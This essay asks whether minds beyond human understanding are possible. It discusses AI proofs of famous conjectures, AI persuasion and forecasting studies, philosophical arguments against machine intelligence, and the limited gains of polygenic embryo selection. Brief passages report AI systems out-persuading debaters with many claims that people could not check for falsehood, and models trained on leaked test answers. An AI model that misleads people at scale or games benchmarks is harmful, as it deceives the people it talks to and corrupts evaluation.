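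Bad writing explains at least some of this. People also write muddled papers, and we don't conclude that they have superior minds. Secrecy is another ordinary explanation. In late October, OpenAI announced a result on a third Millennium problem, the Yang–Mills problem in physics, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

Experts have understood other AI results quickly, in cases where people were already close to the same results. In August, OpenAI published ten results in a paper of nearly 250 pages. Specialists reviewed it over the following days and, according to Scientific American, found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent human papers without proper credit. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech believes one of the October papers is correct.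 That paper drew on techniques he had developed with Maksym Radziwiłł, and people had edited it to make it more readable. The October release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard certain computing tasks are. As rumours of such a proof spread, three computer scientists hurried to publish a major result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

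### The Riemann hypothesis

The best candidate for a result beyond human understanding appeared six weeks later. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that certain points at which a function called zeta equals zero all lie on one straight line. If so, mathematicians can estimate very accurately how many prime numbers there are below any given number. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of Riemann's proposal that he had found with the company's model Claude. He published only code, without an ordinary paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the proof's length as 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

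The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, announced full confidence in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that experts had already confirmed that Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted the steps. According to HeadTopics, one of the checkers took three minutes and fifteen seconds.

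So the theorem is about as certain as a theorem can be, but nobody can yet explain the whole proof. Alpöge steered the research at first, but he says Claude was far ahead of him by the end. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he doesn't yet understand all of the arguments.

For about a week the proof also seemed too long for anyone to read. A specialist who spent one minute on each line and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 145 years. But *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that by 29 November one team had cut it to about 76,000 lines. The same specialist could read that version, which is less than 1/200 the length of the first, in under eight months. A proof's length is therefore weak evidence of a practical gap until people have tried hard to shorten it.

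People could also follow each step of the proof. It builds only on three standard axioms and Mathlib, which people wrote. If the proof is beyond us, it is because we can't see why all those steps lead to the conclusion. The difficulty might lie in a new definition. In Boolos's example, the proof depended mostly on one good definition, and a reader can check how a proof uses a definition without seeing why anyone would have thought of it.

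The Riemann proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains an idea like that, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Terence Tao, quoted in the article, had said in March that mathematicians value the problem partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Alpöge says the breakthrough came on 15 November from combining several existing methods. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people created.

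Hours after Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians learned of a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. It has gaps, and experts are still working through it. If specialists need months to understand a long proof by a human, we can't conclude much from their failure to understand a machine's proof in nine days.

None of these results is old enough to be good evidence of a gap, because specialists haven't yet caught up on reading them. The evidence would be good if, ten years from now, specialists could still only check the Riemann proof while AI systems regularly used its ideas to solve other problems.

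### Success that nobody can explain

A machine might also keep succeeding at some practical task while the people who study it can't work out how. To rule out luck, researchers would have to choose the measure of success in advance and run many trials. To rule out speed and extra information, they would have to give human rivals the same facts and enough time to use them. If experts then studied everything the machine had done and still couldn't match it, they would have reason to suspect that it understood something they did not.

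The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt that AI will leave people far behind at most practical tasks. They argue that we are much more powerful than our distant ancestors because we have better tools and more knowledge, not better brains, and that AI is another such tool. They think few real tasks are like chess, where machines far outplay us. In political forecasting, for instance, much of the error comes from events that nobody could foresee, so skilled people may already be near the limit. They therefore predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people with good tools at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

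This claim is about performance, so it doesn't support the view that no mind could be beyond human understanding. Even if it's true, another mind could have concepts we lack and gain almost nothing from them in these fields. The claim can be tested, though, and a reply called *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that events have already refuted its predictions about forecasting and persuasion, or soon will.

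#### Persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated how far they agreed with a policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters were paid to research the issues and could win cash prizes. The AI systems changed people's opinions more than any group of human persuaders did. The team found no good evidence that any of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two experiments was better than the AI.

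The team then tried to find out why. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could question the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The team also tested a version of the AI that had to write roughly as slowly and briefly as a debater.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Change in opinion compared with unrestricted AI |
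|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points less |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points less |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points less |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | less than 1 | – |

When limited to human speed and length, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation under those limits, compared with about 37 without them. Across all the groups, the number of claims was a very good predictor of how much people changed their minds, and a better one than the number of accurate claims.

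The experiment doesn't show why more claims are more persuasive, and the restriction changed speed and length together, so their effects can't be separated. But the debaters had no trouble understanding what the AI was doing. They couldn't type that fast or remember that much, which makes the result a clear case of superhuman performance from speed and recall.

It is still evidence against the idea that people are near the limit of persuasion, at least in writing. In the fourth experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. This doesn't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since people were deciding how much of a £1 bonus to give, which is not a serious sacrifice. The effects on opinion also faded. Among people contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9,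 and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

The participants were also bad at noticing false claims. Their sense of whether a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were inaccurate. A machine could therefore mislead many people using only ideas they could understand.

#### Forecasting

AI has also caught up with the best human forecasters, sooner than Metaculus, one of the main forecasting platforms, expected. In February, Metaculus (2026) reported that professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems roughly level with "superforecasters", the most accurate human forecasters, on a changing set of questions. On 5 September, an AI system won one of Metaculus's seasonal cups for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other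 AI systems came second and fifth.

Winning one forecasting tournament doesn't prove much, because many people and programs enter and one of them has to come first. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, says these tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict contests. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says AI now equals or beats the best people on standard questions, but the experts consulted for it thought AI was still worse than superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

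Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully *better* than trained people, so a tie does not refute them. But their prediction looks much less safe than it did in 2025, when the best AI systems clearly did worse.

It is fairly clear how these systems make their forecasts. *Tetlock Among the Machines* says that AI generally has worse judgement than people but can do research in half an hour that would take its author a week. For one question in a Metaculus tournament, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, which a person could also do with a translator and enough time.

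The systems can also give their reasons. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, one was asked how likely it was that Americans would get half as many colds by 2040. After five minutes it answered 7 per cent and gave reasons anyone can follow: over 200 viruses cause colds, the project to stop them had little time for trials and approval, few people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness, and nobody counts colds well enough to confirm a fall.

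The reasons a system gives, like those a person gives, may not be what produced its answer. Researchers could test this by giving skilled forecasters the system's reasons without its forecast, then comparing their forecasts with the system's. If the system were far more accurate year after year and its reasons didn't help others catch up, that would suggest it was relying on something it couldn't convey, but no one has reported a forecaster like that.

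### More results than people can study

AI performs better than the best people in several fields, but so far there is very little evidence of ideas that people couldn't learn. Where researchers have had time to study how a machine wins, as in chess and persuasion, they have been able to understand it. The new mathematics is the one field where many experts don't understand what a machine has done, and they have only just started trying to.

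Mathematicians may never finish understanding these results. If three specialists need six months to understand one of the 372 results from October, understanding all of them would take 558 person-years. The world has enough mathematicians for that, but if AI companies published as much every month, about 6,700 mathematicians would have to work on the results full time. Von Neumann regretted that no single person could keep up with mathematics, and now the whole profession might be unable to. Mathematicians could understand any one of the theorems, but most would go unread.

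These numbers are only an illustration. AI may also make the work easier by writing better explanations. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in these papers if they understood them. He thinks this is a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people are happy to let AI do the understanding too. If they are, engineers and governments could come to depend on results that no person has understood, even though many people could have.

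## Arguments that a machine cannot have such a mind

Letting AI do the understanding makes sense only if machines can understand. Several well-known arguments conclude that they can't, or that they must fall short of the human mind in some other way. Many people who dismiss the singularity rely on one of these arguments. The arguments differ greatly in how much they would rule out if correct.

### Gödel's theorem

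In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic, as long as a program can check the proofs. Rules are consistent if they never prove both a statement and its opposite. For any such rules, Gödel could write down a statement G about whole numbers that is true exactly when the rules can't prove G. If the rules could prove G, they could also prove that a proof of G exists, which amounts to the opposite of G. So consistent rules can't prove G, which means G is true.

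The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from this theorem in 1961 that minds are not machines, and Roger Penrose developed the argument in books of 1989 and 1994. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Suppose a machine M can prove exactly the statements of arithmetic that an ideal human mathematician can prove.
2. The mathematician can see that M's rules are consistent.
3. So she can work out that M's statement G is true and that M can't prove it.
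4. So she can prove something that M can't, which contradicts step 1.
5. M could be any machine, so no machine matches her.

Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) lists what the argument assumes beyond the mathematics. It assumes that the ideal mathematician never endorses a false statement of this kind, or at least has good reason to trust the machine's rules, and that M is one fixed machine that nobody keeps strengthening.

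Critics usually attack step 2. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* M's rules are consistent, then G is true, and M can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that M's rules are consistent. But M is supposed to match everything she can prove, so she would in effect have to know that her own reasoning never leads to a contradiction. People don't know this about themselves. Gottlob Frege, one of the greatest logicians, spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he thought were sound, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction.

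Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are only slips. Inconsistent rules can be used to prove anything, including 1 = 2, but people don't believe everything, and they withdraw a claim when someone shows them that it contradicts another. That is true of people, but a programmer can make a machine do the same. Removing contradictions as they turn up also doesn't show that none are left.

People have blind spots of the same kind as M's. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, so the sentence is true, and everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it. Nobody would conclude that the rest of us have a higher kind of mind than Lucas.

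Even if the argument succeeded, it would rule out very little. It would show that no computer has exactly the mathematical powers of an ideal person, but a computer could still prove thousands of theorems that no person could, and outdo everyone at physics and politics. The machine-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis stays within a standard set of axioms, so Gödel's limit didn't prevent it. Penrose thinks that brains use physical processes no computer can simulate. If so, his argument would not apply to a device built to use the same processes.

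### Thought beyond Turing machines

The cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord claims in a podcast interview, Multiverses' *Hypercomputation*, that people can solve problems that no Turing machine can.

One of Bringsjord's arguments concerns functions, meaning rules that give a whole number for every whole number, such as doubling. We can list all programs, but Cantor's reasoning about real numbers also shows that no list can include every function. So programs can compute only a tiny share of all functions. He once told Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that it would be very odd if minds confined to this tiny share could prove so many theorems about the rest.

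An ordinary computer can check a proof about a problem that no computer can solve, because proving a theorem about something is different from computing it. For example, Mathlib, the library behind the Riemann proof, contains a computer-checkable proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every program whether it will ever stop.

Bringsjord also points out that software engineers face the problem of whether two programs compute the same function all the time, though no Turing machine can decide this for every pair of programs. But engineers solve it only for particular programs, which machines can do too. Suppose one program outputs 0 for every number. Another takes a number n, checks whether the nth even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and outputs 0 if it is and 1 if it isn't. The programs compute the same function only if Goldbach's conjecture of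 1742 is true, and mathematicians worked on that for more than 250 years without settling it. If people had a general power to compare programs, somebody could have used it to settle the conjecture.

The podcast's host notes that if Bringsjord is right, human minds must work by mechanisms we know nothing about. It would also follow that no computer of the present kind could do everything a person can. But Bringsjord also says that the problems beyond Turing machines form an infinite hierarchy, and that comparing programs comes "pretty much at the start". If human minds can solve only the problems near the start, there is a lot of room for minds that can solve harder ones.

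### Wiedermann's hierarchy

In "A Computability Argument Against Superintelligence" (2012), the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann used this hierarchy to argue that more computing power won't produce a superintelligence. The hierarchy sorts questions by how far they are from anything a program can settle. These are its lowest levels, leaving out the mirror image that each has:

| Level | Example | How you could confirm that the answer is yes |
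|---|---|---|
| Computable | Is 91 a prime number? | A calculation that always finishes |
| Σ₁ | Will this program ever stop? | Run it and see it stop, though if the answer is no you may wait forever |
| Σ₂ | Is there a number that makes this program run forever? | Find the number, then show that the program never stops, which no amount of running can do |

Wiedermann placed human intelligence no higher than Σ₂ and called anything above the human level superintelligence. Some problems in this region grow harder faster than any computable function. One is finding which Turing machine with a given number of states runs longest before stopping. Going from five states to six raises the record from millions of steps to more than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below. Doubling the speed of computers every year makes no real difference at that scale.

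Wiedermann's placement of humans in the hierarchy assumes that minds are systems that interact with their surroundings and change over time in ways that no single program lays down in advance, rather like a computer whose owner keeps replacing its parts. In theory, such systems can do more than a Turing machine. But nobody has shown that people do, and an upper limit on human intelligence doesn't show that we reach it. Computers also interact with their surroundings, and engineers keep changing them, so if interaction and change can place a brain higher in the hierarchy, they may do the same for a machine.

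A defender could reply that even an evolving machine won't rise above our level just by getting faster. That may be true, but the argument could establish no more than that. The hierarchy has places for minds above the human level, so Wiedermann didn't show that such minds are contradictory. Minds on the same level can also differ enormously. A schoolchild and Bernhard Riemann would be on the same level, and so might Riemann and a machine whose work he could never follow.

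### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, claim that a machine as intelligent as a person is mathematically impossible. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. Their argument, slightly shortened, is this:

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to engineer it is to emulate the human mind and nervous system in software.
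3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
5. The human mind and nervous system form a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

They add that a machine could start a singularity only by persuading people to help it reach very complicated goals, which only an AGI could do. Since they think AGI is impossible, they conclude that a singularity is too. They say that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general abilities of even a crow, and they compare AGI with perpetual motion. The second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) makes the same core argument.

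A complex system in their sense has properties such as chaos, dependence on context and a constant supply of energy from outside. Organisms and the weather are examples. They call a nuclear reactor a logic system, which engineers can predict, but it becomes complex if it gets out of control.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) rely most on a property called *non-ergodicity*. Roughly, a process is non-ergodic if an average over many cases doesn't tell you what will happen in one case over time. They borrow an example from Peters, in which a gambler's money grows by half or shrinks by 40 per cent in each round, with equal chances. If many people start with $100 each, their average grows by 5 per cent a round, to $105 after the first. But someone who wins once and loses once has $90. After 100 rounds the expected average is about $13,150, while a gambler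 with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents.

A language model's training on past examples guarantees nothing about new cases unless they come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps changing, so this condition always fails. Perhaps it does, but people have no such guarantee either. Doctors who trained before 2020 had no guarantee that they could treat Covid patients, but many learned to. The gamble is also an awkward example for their argument, because one line of arithmetic models it completely. Landgrebe and Smith say that this doesn't generalise to real complex systems. But then non-ergodicity alone can't make a system impossible to model.

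### Building what nobody can model

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith call AGI mathematically impossible without proving it mathematically. Turing, by contrast, derived a contradiction from the assumption that a program could solve the halting problem. Landgrebe and Smith show at most that no method known today can model a brain. To rule out future methods, they say that the advance needed would have to be greater than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists thought it would never come. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus.

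He also doubts that AGI needs a complete model of anything. Human drivers have accidents, so a self-driving car only has to be about as safe as they are. Landgrebe and Smith (2024) reply in *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do* that they never asked for perfection. They say that nobody knows how to emulate the intelligence of a parrot, let alone a person, "at any level of exactness".

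Step 3 is a more serious problem, because people often build things they can't model. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." In their own reply, Landgrebe and Smith mention that there is no mathematical model of how friction slows a car's tyres, and that engineers need a way to test a machine, but the test doesn't have to be mathematical. They also point out that people can create intelligence without mathematics by having children. Engineers also produce language models partly by testing. A training program adjusts a model's numbers until its answers improve, without anyone writing down how it should answer every question, and the engineers then try it out.

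Landgrebe and Smith reply that a trained network is still a logic system, in effect one very long equation, and that no logic system can run the processes of a complex system. But in their 2026 paper they concede that the behaviour of a complex system may be computable once somebody knows its equations and starting state. They claim only that nobody could ever find these out for a brain, which contains roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. On this view, a computer with the right program might be as intelligent as a person, but people can't discover that program by modelling a brain. Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of a brain could not predict the open world around it, but a brain can't do that either.

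Jonathan Simon makes a similar point in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, according to Landgrebe and Smith's reply. People cope with a world full of complex systems without having adequate models of them, so a computer may be able to as well.

Even if the whole argument is sound, it rules out only computers with general intelligence. Engineers could still build "narrow" systems, and Landgrebe and Smith count both ChatGPT and AlphaGo as narrow. A system could therefore outdo everyone at mathematics, drug design and persuasion, produce work that nobody could follow, and still be narrow in their sense.

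### What became of the predictions about conversation

In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that no machine could master human dialogue "in its full generality" and that a machine can't have general intelligence without doing so. Rapaport quotes more specific claims from their 2022 book. There they say that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network whose replies would suit any given conversation as a whole. They add that a machine might answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question, or persistently fail to understand a pun.

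The prediction about data was wrong, at least for ordinary written conversation. ChatGPT came out a few months after the book. Johnson reports for the University of California that in a Turing test in March 2025, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they did real people. These were short text chats, and Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that people still disagree about whether any language model has passed the test. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI systems also out-persuaded elite debaters through conversation, and chatbots now explain most puns easily.

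Landgrebe and Smith don't think anything has changed. They wrote in 2024 that ChatGPT can respond only to prompts about matters covered in its training material, so it can't deal with anything really new. Their examples of what no machine will do are looking after young children in a playground and silencing a heckler with a witty reply. Sensible parents wouldn't trust a 2026 machine to supervise a playground, so Landgrebe and Smith may be right about that example for some time.

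Their definition of intelligence, taken from the philosopher Max Scheler, is very demanding. An organism behaves intelligently if it suddenly does the right thing in a situation that is new to it, without trial and error and independently of earlier attempts. This would exclude a machine that found a proof after many failed attempts, but it would also exclude most human research. Andrew Wiles's seven years of work on Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, would hardly count.

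In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith turned to the tests on which language models score well. OpenAI had examined 138 problems from a well-known programming test and found faults in 59.4 per cent of them, as well as signs that several companies' models had been trained on some of the answers. Leading models solved over 70 per cent of the problems on that test but only about 23 per cent on a newer one that used private code, though Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems were also harder. Some of the faults in the old test made the models' scores too low, because it rejected correct programs. Leaked answers are a problem for tests of this kind, but they can't explain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because no one had an answer to leak.

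### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego reached the opposite conclusion about the same machines. In a comment in *Nature* in early 2026, they argued that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Johnson, they first set out what general intelligence doesn't require. No person is perfect or an expert in every field, so a machine doesn't have to be either. It also doesn't have to work like a human brain or be smarter than people.

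Chen and his colleagues then sorted the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires adequate conversation, and the middle one requires gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. They judged that the best models met both. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which quotes the comment at length, Chen and his colleagues argue that since we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, we should judge machines the same way.

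Several philosophers objected in the discussion below the Daily Nous article. Tim Maudlin pointed out that a large enough table of ready-made replies could pass any typed test without being intelligent. The table would need a reply to every possible message, and with 30 symbols there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible messages of 1,000 characters, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin knows this, and says he is making a point about concepts. He is right that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence. But he adds that language models prove that an unintelligent system can be much smaller, which assumes that language models are unintelligent. A model with billions of numbers has no room to store a separate reply to every message it answers well, so it must be doing something other than looking up replies.

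He has a better argument about evidence. You can normally tell at a glance that an apple in a shop grew on a tree, but not if you know that the shop also sells very good imitations. Similarly, fluent answers are weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine trained to imitate human writing than in a person. This is a good reason for caution, but it is less convincing when a machine does something without anyone to imitate.

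The researchers argue in their comment that an Oracle of Delphi that gave accurate answers would be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked. Will Conner finds the comment too quick about agency, because he thinks it plausible that a generally intelligent system must form new goals in new situations and pursue them. Daniel Story points out that the researchers define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call it bias when someone asks for the human ability to control a body.

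These disputes are largely about what to call general intelligence. Chen and his colleagues claim only that machines have reached human-level intelligence, so even if they are right, it doesn't follow that a machine could be beyond our understanding. But anyone who says that human-level machines are impossible now has to explain what existing machines lack, without setting a standard that most people couldn't meet.

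### Searle's Chinese room

Another commenter, Ali Hasan, noted that the *Nature* comment didn't deal with John Searle's objection that a machine could give all the right answers without understanding any of them. Searle's famous thought experiment dates from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass him notes in Chinese. He finds the shapes in the book, follows the instructions and passes back other shapes. The rules are so good that the people outside believe they are writing to a native speaker, but the man doesn't even know that the notes are questions. Searle's reasoning was roughly this:

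1. The man does everything that a computer does when it runs a program for answering questions in Chinese.
2. The man doesn't understand Chinese.
3. So running such a program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.
4. Nothing in the example depends on Chinese, so no computer understands anything merely because it runs a program.

According to the *systems reply*, step 3 doesn't follow, because the man is only one part of what runs the program. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese, yet the speaker does. Likewise, the whole system of man, rule book and notes might understand Chinese even though the man doesn't.

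Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply reject this argument. If you ask the man in English whether he likes tea, he gives his own opinion, but if you ask in Chinese, he works through the rules and writes an answer that he can't read and that might be different. His memorised rules may support a second set of beliefs to which he has no access, so his sincere statement that he doesn't understand Chinese wouldn't settle whether that second system does.

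I think the systems reply shows that Searle's conclusion doesn't follow from the fact that the man doesn't understand Chinese. But it doesn't show that the system understands anything, and many people find it hard to believe that a man and a book could. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, describes people who use Searle's argument today to deny that language models are intelligent, though these people accept that the models have passed the Turing test.

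Searle allowed that a machine could think, and Rapaport quotes him as calling our bodies and brains machines. He thought understanding depends on what a brain physically does (a view called biological naturalism), so an artificial device that did the same things could understand too. His argument would rule out only that a machine understands something *because* of the program it runs.

### Superhuman performance without understanding

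Searle's argument sets no limit on how well a machine can perform. Suppose somebody gives the man in the Chinese room a much better rule book, and he now passes out proofs that no mathematician can follow, recipes for drugs that cure people, and a plan for the economy that the government adopts. If Searle is right, there is still no understanding anywhere in the room, so nobody inside could explain the plan to the people outside, who can't understand it either.

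This wouldn't be a singularity in the sense used so far, because that requires the arrival of superior minds, and Searle would deny that the room contains one. But almost everything else Vinge meant by a singularity would still happen, and people would be unable to understand or foresee it. If anything, their situation would be worse, because people have some hope of learning from a teacher who understands the subject, and in Searle's view the room doesn't.

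The claim that the room does not understand is also doubtful. A good enough rule book would let the room explain its plan and apply the same ideas to new cases. Philosophers such as Elgin and de Regt, who connect understanding with abilities, would then have reason to say that the room understands its plan. Searle needs a different sense of "understand", in which something could pass every such test and still understand nothing.

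According to all these arguments, people have something that computers lack, such as mathematical insight, a nervous system too complex to model, or the right kind of brain. None of them gives a reason to think that people have as much of it as any creature could. Landgrebe and Smith believe that people share a basic intelligence with higher animals and have a further kind that those animals lack. They also claim that nobody could engineer a superintelligence from biological material. But both kinds of intelligence they describe evolved without an engineer. Evolution could also produce a mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a crow's, so a mind beyond human understanding might be possible even if no computer could ever have one.

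## How a biological mind could exceed the human range

People who want to build a mind better than ours don't have to start with a machine. They could start with the human brain, which already works, and try to improve it. Vinge and Bostrom both included this among the routes to a superhuman mind. There are four main proposals:

| Method | What it involves | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | Parents make several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and implant the one whose DNA predicts the highest intelligence | Companies sell it |
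| Repeated selection | A laboratory turns cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, makes new embryos from them, and selects again, many times over | Nobody has reported doing it with human cells |
| Gene editing | A laboratory rewrites parts of an embryo's DNA | A few children have edited genes, but nobody has reported editing one for intelligence |
| Brain–computer interface | Surgeons connect a brain to a computer | Some patients use one to communicate or to move a robot arm, but not to become cleverer |

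### The arithmetic of choosing an embryo

People's DNA differs at millions of places, and thousands of these differences seem to have tiny effects on IQ. Researchers estimate the effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. They can then add up the effects in one person's DNA, or one embryo's, to get a *polygenic score*. Parents who implant the embryo with the highest score, instead of one picked at random, can expect this gain on average:

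expected best of n draws × correlation between score and IQ among siblings × spread of IQ among siblings

Suppose there are ten embryos. If you draw ten numbers at random from a bell curve, the largest will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the middle. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the whole population, but siblings are more alike than strangers. If half of the variance lies within families, the spread among siblings is 15 ÷ √2, or about 10.6 points. With a correlation of 0.3, the expected gain is:

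1.54 × 0.3 × 10.6 ≈ 5 points

That would move a child from the middle of the population to about the 63rd percentile.

The correlation has to be measured among siblings, because strangers with different scores often had different upbringings too, which makes the score look more accurate than it is. The best independently tested figure is lower than 0.3. According to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a blog post critical of the industry, current scores explain 4.9 per cent of the variance in IQ. The correlation is the square root of that, about 0.22, so the expected gain from ten embryos is only 3.6 points. The post also cites a large study of siblings in which even a perfect score of this kind would explain only 14 per cent, which would give a gain of about 6 points. For comparison, when someone takes an IQ test twice, a month apart, the two results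 differ by 8 points on average.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, got a similar result by simulation. They randomly paired 919 young Greek men and simulated ten embryos from each pair's DNA. Choosing the embryo with the highest score added about 3 IQ points on average. With five embryos, a typical number for IVF, the gain was about 2.5.

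These are averages, and any one child could turn out very differently. By Karavani and colleagues' formula, a child with a predicted gain of 3 points has a 95 per cent range from about 26 points below the average to 32 above it. The team also studied real families with up to 20 grown children. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of these families, even though genetic scores predict height much better than they predict IQ.

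Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, gave a much larger figure of 11.5 points for the best of ten. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, explains that they assumed a spread of 7.5 points among siblings. Multiplying this by 1.54 gives 11.5, with no reduction for errors in the score. In the formula above, this is equivalent to a correlation of 0.71, where the score explains half of the variance between siblings. The tested score explains about a tenth as much.

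| Number of embryos | Expected best, in standard deviations | Gain with the tested score (0.22) | Gain with the estimated ceiling (0.37) | Gain on Shulman and Bostrom's assumption (0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 | 10.0 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.6 | 12.9 | 24.3 |

Choosing from a hundred times as many embryos only about doubles the gain. Karavani and colleagues, using a simpler approximation, estimated 1.7 times. The table's figures also apply only if the chosen embryo survives, and many don't. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, used records of two groups of IVF patients to allow for failed implantations, miscarriages and other losses. With the scores available in 2016, the expected gain fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

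### What the companies promise

*Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* reports that companies in some countries already offer polygenic screening to IVF patients. Most of the interest is in disease, but a few firms also predict intelligence. *How to Make Superbabies*, a forum post in favour of genetic enhancement, puts the gain from Heliospect's screening at around 3 to 7 IQ points. A reader's comment in the magazine Aporia says that the online calculator of another company, Herasight, shows a gain of about 7 points from choosing the best of ten embryos.

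Herasight's figure of 7 points from ten embryos requires a correlation of 7 ÷ (1.54 × 10.6), or about 0.43, so the score would have to explain 18 per cent of the variance. That is above the 14 per cent ceiling from the sibling study. The ceiling may be too low, because large genetic studies often use short, unreliable tests. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that better testing would raise the share of variance that common genetic differences explain from 33 per cent to 44 per cent. If the sibling ceiling rose in proportion, it would reach nearly 19 per cent, and a gain of 7 points would be possible. But Herasight would then be making a strong claim about its own product, that it is almost as good as any score based on common genetic differences could ever be.

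*Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports that professional societies have warned that polygenic screening isn't ready for clinics. But even if the companies are right, 7 points is less than half a standard deviation. Millions of people differ from their siblings by more than that, and nobody thinks this puts one sibling beyond the other's understanding.

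### Selecting again and again

Selection could go much further if a laboratory repeated it without waiting for anyone to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom described the procedure in four steps:

1. Read the DNA of a set of embryos and pick the ones with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, which should take six months or less.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
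4. Repeat until the changes are as large as you want.

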